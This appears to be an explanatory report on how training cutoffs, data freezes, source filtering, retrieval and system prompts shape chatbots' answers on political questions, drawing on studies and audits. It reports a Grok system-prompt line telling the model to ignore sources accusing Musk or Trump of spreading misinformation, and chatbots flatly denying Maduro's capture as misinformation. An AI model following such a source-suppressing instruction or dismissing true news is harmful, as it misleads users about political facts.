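# How training cutoffs, data freezes and source filtering shape AI answers on political questions

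## The data choices behind a chatbot's political answers

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their answers about a candidate, a law or a war depend partly on instructions from the company that runs the service. They also depend on which texts the developer collected, when it stopped collecting, which texts it then discarded, and how long the service has gone without an update. These data and updating choices are *non-content levers*, meaning they can change a model's answers without telling it what to say. For example, if a developer stops collecting news a month before an election, the model's training data will not include the result.

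Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that only 8% of the 5,273 US adults in an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey were using chatbots for that purpose. Of those users, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Internationally, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called AI their main source. Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% did at least sometimes.

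### From raw text to an answer

Commercial developers mostly describe their methods only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the full method for one of its models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage. The model is far smaller than those behind the big chatbots, but the stages come in broadly the same order.

Developers train a model on a *corpus*, or body of text. Most of Olmo 3's corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents, none later than 31 December 2024. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data, and December 2024 would be a fair one for Olmo 3. The main collection of academic papers also runs to December 2024, but the team's copy of Wikipedia stops at March 2023, a small set of papers included for their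 mathematical notation stops at April 2023, and the mathematical web pages stop at September 2024. The *effective cutoff* is the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source or topic ends, as measured by tests. If Olmo 3 learned about a politician's career mainly from Wikipedia, its knowledge of that career might thin out in spring 2023, whatever the stated cutoff.

The next step is *source filtering*, which means excluding, keeping or reweighting text by where it comes from or how a filter scores it. For Olmo 3, a blocklist removed spam and adult sites, further rules removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and a language detector removed everything that was not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which the team cut to 9.7 billion by deleting copies and near-copies. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes deduplication and quality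 filtering as key steps of data processing in general.

Deduplication changes how much each text counts. If two hundred newspapers reprinted a wire-service story, deduplication can leave a single copy, and the Olmo team kept whichever near-copy the crawl had reached last. The team then changed the balance further by reweighting the remaining pages. Software sorted them into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 quality tiers within each topic, and the team decided how often to repeat each group. One example in the team's report discards the bottom 40% of the text and repeats the top 5% seven times.

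Training begins only at this point, starting with *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a corpus. It learns, for example, which words are likely to follow "The prime minister resigned after", and picks up a lot of information about prime ministers in the process. The larger version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at this stage, followed by smaller rounds on more carefully chosen text. *Post-training* then uses example answers and preferences to set how the model responds to users. A developer might, for instance, supply sample answers on gun control that lay out the main positions, and train the model to prefer answers like them. The whole training run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including nine days of post-training. After that, the model doesn't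 change until someone trains it again.

The model receives two more inputs when people use the service. One is the *system prompt*, text the provider places before every conversation, including instructions and sometimes current facts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies up-to-date information, such as the company's current models, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Updates to this prompt do not apply when programmers use Claude through its programming interface, so the same model can receive different facts depending on how people access it.

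*Retrieval* means looking up documents, usually by web search, when a question is asked and answering from them. A chatbot with search may fetch this week's polls when asked who is ahead in a Senate race. Source filtering happens a second time here, through the choice of which sites enter the search index and which results reach the model. The available text can be skewed even before filtering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, puts the state-media share of web text in Uyghur at 17.8%. An English-only rule like Olmo 3's would remove all Uyghur pages, including independent ones.

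A *freeze* occurs when a provider stops updating a model, a search index or a supplied set of facts while the service keeps answering questions. It happens after release and can affect only one part of a service. For example, a provider that keeps a 2024 list of ministers in its system prompt through 2026 has frozen the list, even if it has since replaced the model.

When the provider does change something, the answers may change too. *Temporal drift* is change over time in the answers a named model or service gives to the same questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) lists several possible causes, including changing web content, unannounced adjustments to the model and undisclosed edits to the system prompt. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), recalled that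 ChatGPT had once refused to help when he brought up politics. In September 2026 he spent hours going over his ballot with it. The difference may be due to drift, or Johnson may have asked differently the second time.

### An instruction and a data choice with the same result

Suppose a user asks two chatbots what critics say about a governor, X. One chatbot's provider has put "do not criticise X" in its system prompt. The other's provider has given no such instruction, but has left the two newspapers that investigated X out of its training data and search index. Both chatbots may give the same bland, favourable description.

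The two models omit the criticism for different reasons, and the difference shows when a user presses them. The model with the instruction may well have learned the criticism in training and be withholding it, so a user who pastes in one of the newspaper articles could get a refusal or a change of subject. The model trained without the two newspapers has little to withhold and will probably discuss the article quite freely. It also isn't missing everything they found, since other outlets will have repeated some of it. The first provider can fix the omission in a minute by deleting the instruction. The second can restore the newspapers to its search index fairly quickly, but has to train again to get them into the model.

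In February 2025, users noticed the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company reversed the change. That July, a new version of the prompt included an instruction to assume that some media information is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

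The February line is an explicit instruction to filter sources when answering. Users found it because xAI lets anyone read Grok's prompts. If someone had instead deleted the pages that make the accusation from Grok's training corpus, the prompts would have contained no such line for users to find.

### Three kinds of political question

How far any of these levers can move an answer depends a lot on what the user is asking.

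Training cutoffs and data freezes directly affect answers about facts that change, such as who holds an office, which party controls a chamber, or whether abortion is legal in a given state this year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, more than a year after Donald Trump's second inauguration, but the system prompt still needed a sentence saying that Trump was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model's knowledge stopped too early but included the fact that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election, so without the sentence the model would deny that he was in office. The early cutoff thus produced a confident error, which is worse than a missing answer. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

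The same remedy appears in the system prompt of a later model, Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted from in August. The prompt describes a dispute over US export controls that postdates the training data. It also directs the model to check for newer information when it can search, which guards against the supplied facts themselves going out of date. Source filtering matters less for questions of this kind, because almost any outlet will name the current officeholder correctly, provided the corpus or the index includes something recent.

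Other questions, such as whether a rent cap worked or a tariff brought jobs back, depend on later evidence. A model whose data ends three months after the policy began has only forecasts, speeches and a first set of figures. With three more years of data, it may have proper evaluations. A later cutoff could therefore reverse the answer even if the model's values stayed the same. An early cutoff makes a policy that later disappointed look too successful, and one that took time to work look too weak. Source filtering plausibly matters too, since it can determine whose evaluations are in the training data. Retrieval can correct these problems if the index is current and includes the evaluations.

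The training cutoff date probably matters least for value disputes, such as whether abortion should be legal. It could still have some effect, because a court ruling or an election changes what people write, but the mix of sources and the post-training seem likely to matter much more. One question isn't enough to measure their influence, because a model's answers may support both a statement and its opposite when the wording changes. Researchers therefore look for a *stance*, a consistent tendency to support or oppose a policy or actor across many wordings of a question.

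In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in training texts with models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training texts and those of the models correlated at 0.88, and most models already showed this match before post-training. This makes it plausible that the mix of sources affects how models answer questions about values, but a correlation over eight issues cannot show what would happen if a developer changed the mix. However, the paper also found that pretraining corpora built by different teams held very similar stances, so ordinary differences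 in curation may not shift a model very far.

Many real questions fit more than one of these categories. "Which country is Crimea in?" looks like something to look up, but the answer could depend on whether the model draws on Russian or Ukrainian media, even if every source is up to date. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* notes that Russian media emphasise who controls the territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise its internationally recognised status.

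### Effect and intention

Data choices can have unintended political effects. Ettinger and colleagues give mundane reasons for theirs. They removed spam and duplicates because these waste computing time, and they reused Wikipedia text from an earlier dataset without updating it. Their crawler for academic papers obeyed websites' rules about automated access and did not bypass paywalls, and a later filter removed documents that exposed private details about people. To set the balance of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and looked for the mix that would do best on a set of tests in which mathematics, code and question answering featured prominently. The resulting mix gave much more room to science and software, which left a smaller share for other topics.

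Cost also explains why cutoffs lag. Building the base model took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, and no developer will repeat that stage every time a minister resigns. Cost, quality and legal caution probably set most cutoffs and filters at commercial companies too, though this is an inference from the open models and the economics. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources.

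Metaxa and Engler argue that the political outputs of language models are "neither accidental nor unconnected" from their developers' outlook, and they cite the companies' published aims, such as Anthropic's "political even-handedness". These aims are good evidence that companies think about the politics of their answers, but weaker evidence about any particular cutoff or blocklist. Metaxa and Engler themselves write that developers make these choices "intentionally or not".

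Repeated testing can show that a chatbot's answers lean, but showing that somebody intended this takes other evidence, such as internal messages or a public admission like Babuschkin's. In an intermediate case, which may turn out to be the most common, a company filters for quality, later learns that the filter tilts the chatbot's answers on a topic such as immigration, and leaves it in place because changing it would be expensive. The tilt began as a side effect, but the company has then decided to keep it.

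## How the date at which training data ends changes an answer

A training cutoff leaves a model with no text about later events and limits what it learns about the months just before the cutoff. People go on writing about an election or a new law for years, so a corpus that stops two months after the event includes only a small part of what they will eventually write.

Both effects appear in ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of small models that He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built to study financial forecasting and describe in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. The models' training text ends in successive years, from 1999 to 2024. The team gave each model a list of recent US presidents and the years they took office, with the final name left blank. No model named a president elected after its cutoff, but for all five elections tested from 2000 onwards, the model whose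 text ended in the election year also failed to name the winner. The 2016 model filled the blank with "Martin Luther King", while the 2017 model answered "Donald Trump". The first model to name Barack Obama, who was elected in 2008, was the 2010 model.

The presidents test is a little unfair, because winners take office in January, after an election-year model's text has ended. The team's test on major events doesn't have this problem. The 2020 model completed a sentence about the global economy in 2020 with a reference to the Spanish flu, even though Covid had dominated the news for most of that year. The 2021 model's completion began to spell "coronavirus". The Brexit referendum also appeared a year late, though the 2003 SARS outbreak and the 2008 financial crisis appeared on time. The base models were trained on only about 70 billion tokens, roughly an eightieth of the number used for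 the larger Olmo 3 model, and some later ones got Obama wrong again. A commercial model would probably pick up a major event from much less coverage, so the one-year lag is not necessarily typical.

The date attached to a corpus can also make it look fresher than it is. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted web pages for their own series of models by the date a crawler collected them. They point out that a page collected in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s. A year's worth of crawled pages therefore contains a lot of older writing, and less about the newest events than the label suggests.

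Evaluations of a policy also appear later than the first speeches and forecasts about it, so a corpus that ends early gives more weight to the opening arguments than a later one does. General attitudes can change too. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to estimate survey results from different periods, includes a French question on whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. It reports that the most common answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020.

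### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country starts charging drivers to enter its big cities on 1 March 2024. One developer's training data ends on 30 June 2024 and another's ends on 30 June 2026. Each includes every document about the charge published by its end date. The counts in this table are invented.

| Documents about the charge (invented) | Corpus ending June 2024 | Corpus ending June 2026 |
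|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and campaign statements | 240 for, 360 against | 240 for, 360 against |
| News and commentary after the start | 60 for, 140 against | 500 for, 300 against |
| Evaluations | none | 160 for, 40 against |
| Total | 300 for, 500 against | 900 for, 700 against |
| Share in favour | 37.5% | 56.25% |

Most of the text in the earlier corpus opposes the charge and most of the text in the later one supports it, even though neither developer has filtered out a source or given its model an instruction. If the evaluations had found that the charge did not reduce traffic, the later corpus might have contained more opposition to it than the earlier one.

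The early documents still make up half of the later corpus, while the evaluations, which are the best evidence, make up an eighth. The later corpus also has few documents about its final months. If a court strikes down the charge in May 2026, the corpus might have 40 documents about the ruling by the end of June and 1,600 that describe the charge as planned or in force. A model trained on this corpus could easily describe the charge as current law.

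Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances closely match those in their training text. On their scale, a stance near 1 or −1 means that a model consistently agrees or disagrees with a statement, and a stance near 0 means that it goes back and forth. A model that exactly reproduced the balance of these counts would score (300 − 500) / 800 = −0.25 with the early corpus and (900 − 700) / 1,600 = 0.125 with the later one. Both scores are fairly close to zero, so a user who asked several times would get mixed answers from either model, leaning modestly towards disagreement with the early corpus and towards agreement with the later one. Post-training could hide even that difference by teaching both models to present both sides.

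### Political text from before and after January 2017

The best-known experiment on political training text predates today's chatbots. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two finished models on partisan material. The models were RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI.

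The team assembled six corpora of about the same size. Three came from news outlets on the left, centre and right, and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums on the discussion site Reddit. The team removed hateful posts and articles beforehand to test the effect of text that most developers would regard as clean.

The researchers scored the models with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a position from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (liberal to conservative). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I … with this statement", and the researchers compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote free responses, which a separate program classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

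Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and liberal end, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The most striking shift was RoBERTa's move from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on social questions and 0.61 on economic ones, and news text moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to the ends of the scale.

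The questionnaire results partly carried over to practical tasks. When the team trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning versions did the opposite.

Feng and colleagues split each of the six corpora at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate models on the earlier and later parts. In most cases the model trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, which the team attributes to growing polarisation in the news and on social media. However, RoBERTa ended up further to the economic left when trained on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar shift with right-leaning news. The team speculates that the models had picked up anti-establishment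 feeling about the economy on the American right.

This is useful evidence because the date changed while the type of source and its leaning stayed the same. But the experiment replaced old text with new text, whereas a developer who moves a cutoff forward normally keeps the old text and adds to it. In the invented example, replacing the text would mean comparing the first 800 documents, of which 37.5% favour the charge, with the next 800, of which 75% do. The two actual corpora differ by only half as much because the later one includes both sets of documents. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the effect of moving a cutoff.

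Both models were also small and already old in 2023, and neither had the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot. The team acknowledges that the questionnaire has been criticized for vague statements, unclear scoring and libertarian bias. It is also hard to know how a one-point shift would appear in an ordinary conversation about taxes.

The effect of partisan text has since been reported in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that training the model on political text from Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia caused a 14.4-percentage-point shift in the gap between how often it adopted left-wing and right-wing users' positions. No similar follow-up seems to exist for the split by date.

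### A model whose text stops in 1930

Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has the most extreme cutoff of any sizeable chatbot. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931, a date they chose because US copyright on such works has expired. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons (talkie-lm).

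To check the cutoff, the team gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured its "surprise" at each one:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

Text that the model predicts easily gets a low surprise score. The scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Later events might just be harder to describe in predictable words, and a comparison with an ordinary model helps to check this. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose after the cutoff in the models limited to historical text but stayed fairly flat in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta.

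Some text from after the cutoff still got into the training data. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. Post-training added more modern influence, since the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote listicles after post-training.

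However, leaked facts don't necessarily appear in every answer. When a user asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie answered that there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the answer also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and of possible conflict between China and Japan. This is a reasonable forecast for someone writing in 1930. Talkie also described a 2026 in which steamships link London and New York in ten days.

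The differences on social questions are larger. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 12 contested subjects, including contraception, the death penalty, abortion, gun permits and women in high office. They turned questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, for example about a married woman taking a job when her husband can support the household. They sampled each model's completions repeatedly and gave priority to the most common side. The two models' completions were on opposite sides for ten of the 12 subjects. In talkie's completions, hitting a misbehaving child was "justifiable" and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful".

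Ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how often the models would disagree on politics in general, because the team looked for contested moral questions. They also had to make GPT-5.5 choose a side, after 94 of its first 300 completions avoided doing so. Talkie is only a rough guide to public opinion in its time. Its majority answer matched the closest available polls, which date from 1936 onwards, on five of the eight questions taken from Gallup surveys.

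The cutoff cannot explain the whole contrast either, since GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model with different post-training. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie in its cutoff alone. They suggest the modern twin as a closer match, which would remove the differences in architecture and computing. But talkie's text comes from printed works, often badly scanned, while the twin's comes from the web. A much narrower group of people could get into print in 1930 than can put up a web page now. Comparing the twins would therefore still mix the effect of the date with that of the sources.

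Other historical models reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". One model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger one imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory population figures. The phrase itself makes this kind of text likely, and the larger model wrote a birth notice when given a neutral news opening.

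### Models trained to successive dates

A better way to isolate the cutoff's effect is to train several models by the same method and change only the date at which their training data ends. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one such series, ChronoGPT, whose yearly models have cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. DatedGPT consists of 12 models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with 4 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens.

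Their makers wanted to remove hindsight from financial research. A model that appears to predict the 2008 crash may just have read about it. Telling a modern model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve this, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove the hindsight.

The financial tests still offer a clue about politics because the models had to make judgements, not just recall facts. Yan and colleagues had their models label 61,290 items of company news as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They compared labels from the 2024 model, whose training data covered the whole period, with labels from models whose data ended the year before each item. A one-standard-deviation rise in the label was associated with an extra next-day return of 0.33% for the 2024 model and 0.28% for the earlier ones. Later text therefore seems to have changed how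 the models judged the same headline. The effect is modest, and He and colleagues found little sign of it in ChronoGPT, whose latest model did not do best across all periods.

The Ranke-4B series, from a team of economic historians in Zurich, is the most relevant to political and moral attitudes. Its models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, according to Luo and colleagues. Göttlich and colleagues write that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than prompting does, but their article gives no scores showing whether attitudes change from one cutoff to the next. None of the published tests on the more recent series appears to measure political stance either.

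### The clinical test and its missing political equivalent

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tests the effect of the cutoff more directly, using medical guidelines. It compares the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines on treating Covid. The researchers generated 363 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between the two versions, then put the same questions to models from OpenAI and Meta under identical settings.

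GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the newer guidelines came out, did much worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. The study attributes the improvement to the period the training data covers, not just to the number of parameters.

The design picks out questions to which the date should matter well, and finding the same pattern in two companies' models strengthens the evidence. But the design does not fully isolate the effect of the cutoff. GPT-5 differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in almost every respect, and a generally better model might have scored higher even with the same cutoff. A useful control would be questions on advice that stayed the same between 2021 and 2023. If the old models did nearly as well as the new ones on those, general ability would be a much less likely explanation for the pattern.

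The list of presidents that He and colleagues used is already a rough equivalent for political facts, and their test varies the training method far less than the clinical study does. No equivalent seems to exist for political stances. A test of stances also couldn't copy the clinical one exactly, because no official guideline makes one answer on immigration correct in 2021 and another correct in 2023.

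However, the materials for a test already exist. Researchers could choose policies whose evidence or public support changed on a known date, write many versions of a statement about each, and put them to all 12 DatedGPT models. As a control, they could add value questions on which opinion had barely changed. The models' average scores on general benchmarks range only from 39.4 to 41.8, so it would be hard to attribute a change in stance to ability. ChronoGPT-Instruct would be a useful second series because all its models received the same post-training, restricted to material that would have made sense before 2000. He et al. suspect that this shared training blurred the differences between years, so a shift that appeared despite it would be stronger evidence that the cutoff affects answers.

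## What happens when a model or its search is left un-updated

A model's training cutoff is fixed, so its knowledge falls further behind events the longer it stays in service. Providers can narrow the gap by replacing the model, searching the web or adding recent facts to the system prompt. Each of these remedies can lapse, and search can fail in two ways, so there are four kinds of freeze to distinguish.

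| What goes un-updated | Who controls it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers set in training) | The provider, and sometimes a user who picks an older model | Answers that stop at the old cutoff, with or without a warning |
| The answer, because the service doesn't search | The provider's software or the model, question by question; users can sometimes switch search on | A fluent answer, usually with no links |
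| The search index, or the web pages in it | The search provider and the owners of the websites | An answer with links, which looks current |
| Facts in the system prompt | The provider | A confident statement that was true when somebody wrote it |

In the second row, the web may be perfectly up to date. The user gets the frozen model's memory because the service never looked.

### Older models that stay in service

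In November 2026 Anthropic still offered Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2026, to people who preferred it or had unfinished work with it. The prompt dated 9 November in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian edition of the company's documentation, tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff if it can't check them. If a user with search switched off asks who won the midterm elections of 3 November, the model should say it doesn't know and suggest a web search.

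An older model can also have older instructions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a newer model's prompt from the same date, which has detailed guidance on treating candidates alike and helping people decide how to vote, while the Opus 4.7 prompt has neither. Two people asking about the same ballot on the same day could therefore get different facts and have their questions handled differently if one uses the older model and the other the newer one.

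### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in an attack on Caracas. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and the AI search service Perplexity also rejected the premise. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

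Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT this time searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

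Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Routing software determines when to search, using signals from the question and its context. The companies don't disclose how it works. The software may wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave Wired a different reason for its error. He said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which could have produced an answer from stale data.

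The Tow Center's retest is good evidence that the cutoff isn't the full explanation, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT was inconsistent. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did and found that OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem. If so, ChatGPT may have answered correctly every time from then on, and the Tow Center tested the repaired version. There was also far more coverage to find by 5 January. Asking the question fifty times within an hour on the first day would have helped to show whether the answers varied. But whether ChatGPT was inconsistent or had been patched, the correct answer came from a search, so the Tow Center's complaint is still valid. It argues that a company that advertises live search has a product defect if the search doesn't start for a plain question about the news.

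### Why a denial is worse than "I don't know"

A model whose training text ends in September 2024 will contain no report of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place:

P(no report in the training text | raid) = P(no report in the training text | no raid) = 1

The two probabilities are equal, so the missing reports are no evidence either way. Someone who had read that morning's news and found no reports would have had real evidence against the raid. ChatGPT's answer treated the lack of reports in its old training data as if it were a lack of reports in current news. Because countries rarely seize each other's presidents, the model had some reason to be surprised, but that justifies doubt and a search, not a flat denial.

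Someone who reads that the chatbot's information ends in 2024 will probably check a news site, but a denial gives them a reason not to and may turn them against accurate reports they have already seen. ChatGPT's answer attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, among other things. Perplexity's answer mentioned that its information dated from late 2025, but also suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. The Tow Center warns that answers like these could persuade users that somebody has manipulated them.

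Such denials also tend to favor whatever was true at the frozen model's cutoff, such as the old president or the old law, so the party that benefits depends on who was in office then. Without the extra sentence in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would have erred against Trump, and a model frozen in 2026 could err in his favor after the next change of president.

### Election answers in ten states

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of how often its models search when asked about the US midterms. It used more than 600 prompts on topics such as candidates, polls and voting procedures. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, which left the other 8% and 5% to the models' memory. Anthropic's three published examples all mention the 2026 midterms by name, which makes the need for a search fairly obvious, but users won't always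 be that specific.

An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, found that searching doesn't guarantee a current answer either. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states. They asked them in June 2026, in English and in Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ones a voter might ask, such as whether someone else can return a ballot. The other five were leading questions based on disputed claims about fraud and similar controversies, and the chatbots rebutted about nine in ten of those.

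The researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources, and analysts compared the chatbots' answers to the voter questions with them. They counted an answer as outdated if it presented a previous election's arrangements or a recently changed law as current. The results for the 900 English answers to voter questions were:

| Verdict | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% |
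| Correct at its core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% |
| Outdated | 6% |
| Inaccurate in some other way | 6% |

Outdated answers made up only about a fifth of the faulty ones. More than half of the outdated answers came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chatbot gave outdated answers to 20% of the English questions, or about 30 of 150. The other five chatbots averaged roughly 3%.

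Outdated answers can be hard to tell from other errors. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late, which de la Fuente and colleagues present as a basic factual error. But Election Day was 4 November in 2025, so the model may have reused the previous year's date.

The audit also provides some evidence of stale search results. Arizona voters whose ballot signatures don't match have five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem, under a law covering the 2024 to 2026 elections. Every chatbot except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the older deadline of five business days. In November 2026, the older deadline would have been Tuesday the 10th instead of Sunday the 8th, so a voter who trusted one of these chatbots could have been two days late.

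No chatbot got more than 70% of the Arizona answers fully right, and their scores were fairly close together. The researchers take this as a sign that current information was hard to find, since weaknesses in particular models would have spread the scores out, as they did in Ohio, where scores ranged from 30% to 83%. They advise election officials to look for old pages and PDFs that are still live on their sites. If such pages contributed to the errors, the problem lies partly with the public web, but the audit provides no way to distinguish an old official page from an old copy of a page in a search index. Old model weights could also have contributed.

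Answers seem to have suffered more when the model did not search. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model probably had not searched in these cases. Overall, 55% of Spanish answers to voter questions were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Most of the gap came from missing details rather than old or false information.

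These rates are probably higher than a typical American voter would encounter, because ISD chose the states partly for recent changes to their election rules. It asked each question only once. It also reached every chatbot except Muse Spark through a programming interface, which may leave out the system prompt that ordinary users get. That could greatly affect how often answers are outdated. DeepSeek described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, which it might not have done if a system prompt had supplied the date.

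### Facts added to the system prompt

The easiest way to fill gaps left by a data freeze is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. In 2025, Anthropic used the prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tell the models that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in November 2024 and taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events fall before the models' stated cutoff, the end of January 2025. Anthropic presumably added these facts because the training data contained little text from after the election.

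The Haiku prompt instructs the model neither to agree with nor to deny claims about later events, and to mention that the user can turn on search. The Sonnet prompt instructs the model to search for such events without asking, especially deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. The question about Maduro falls under this instruction.

Facts in a prompt can also become outdated. Trump's inauguration date will always be correct, but the same prompts also describe him as "the current president", which will stop being true. If a provider's prompt had listed Maduro as Venezuela's current president, its model would have been even more likely to deny the news on 3 January. It is safer to list dated events, particularly with a reminder that things may have changed since.

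The notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt follows this approach. It explains that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US Department of Commerce controls, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted them. According to the notice, the model has no other source of information about these events. Anthropic, a party to the affair, wrote the account and linked to its own statement for more detail. The notice requires a fair and accurate answer but doesn't give the government's reasons, so without search the model has very little information on which to base a fair answer.

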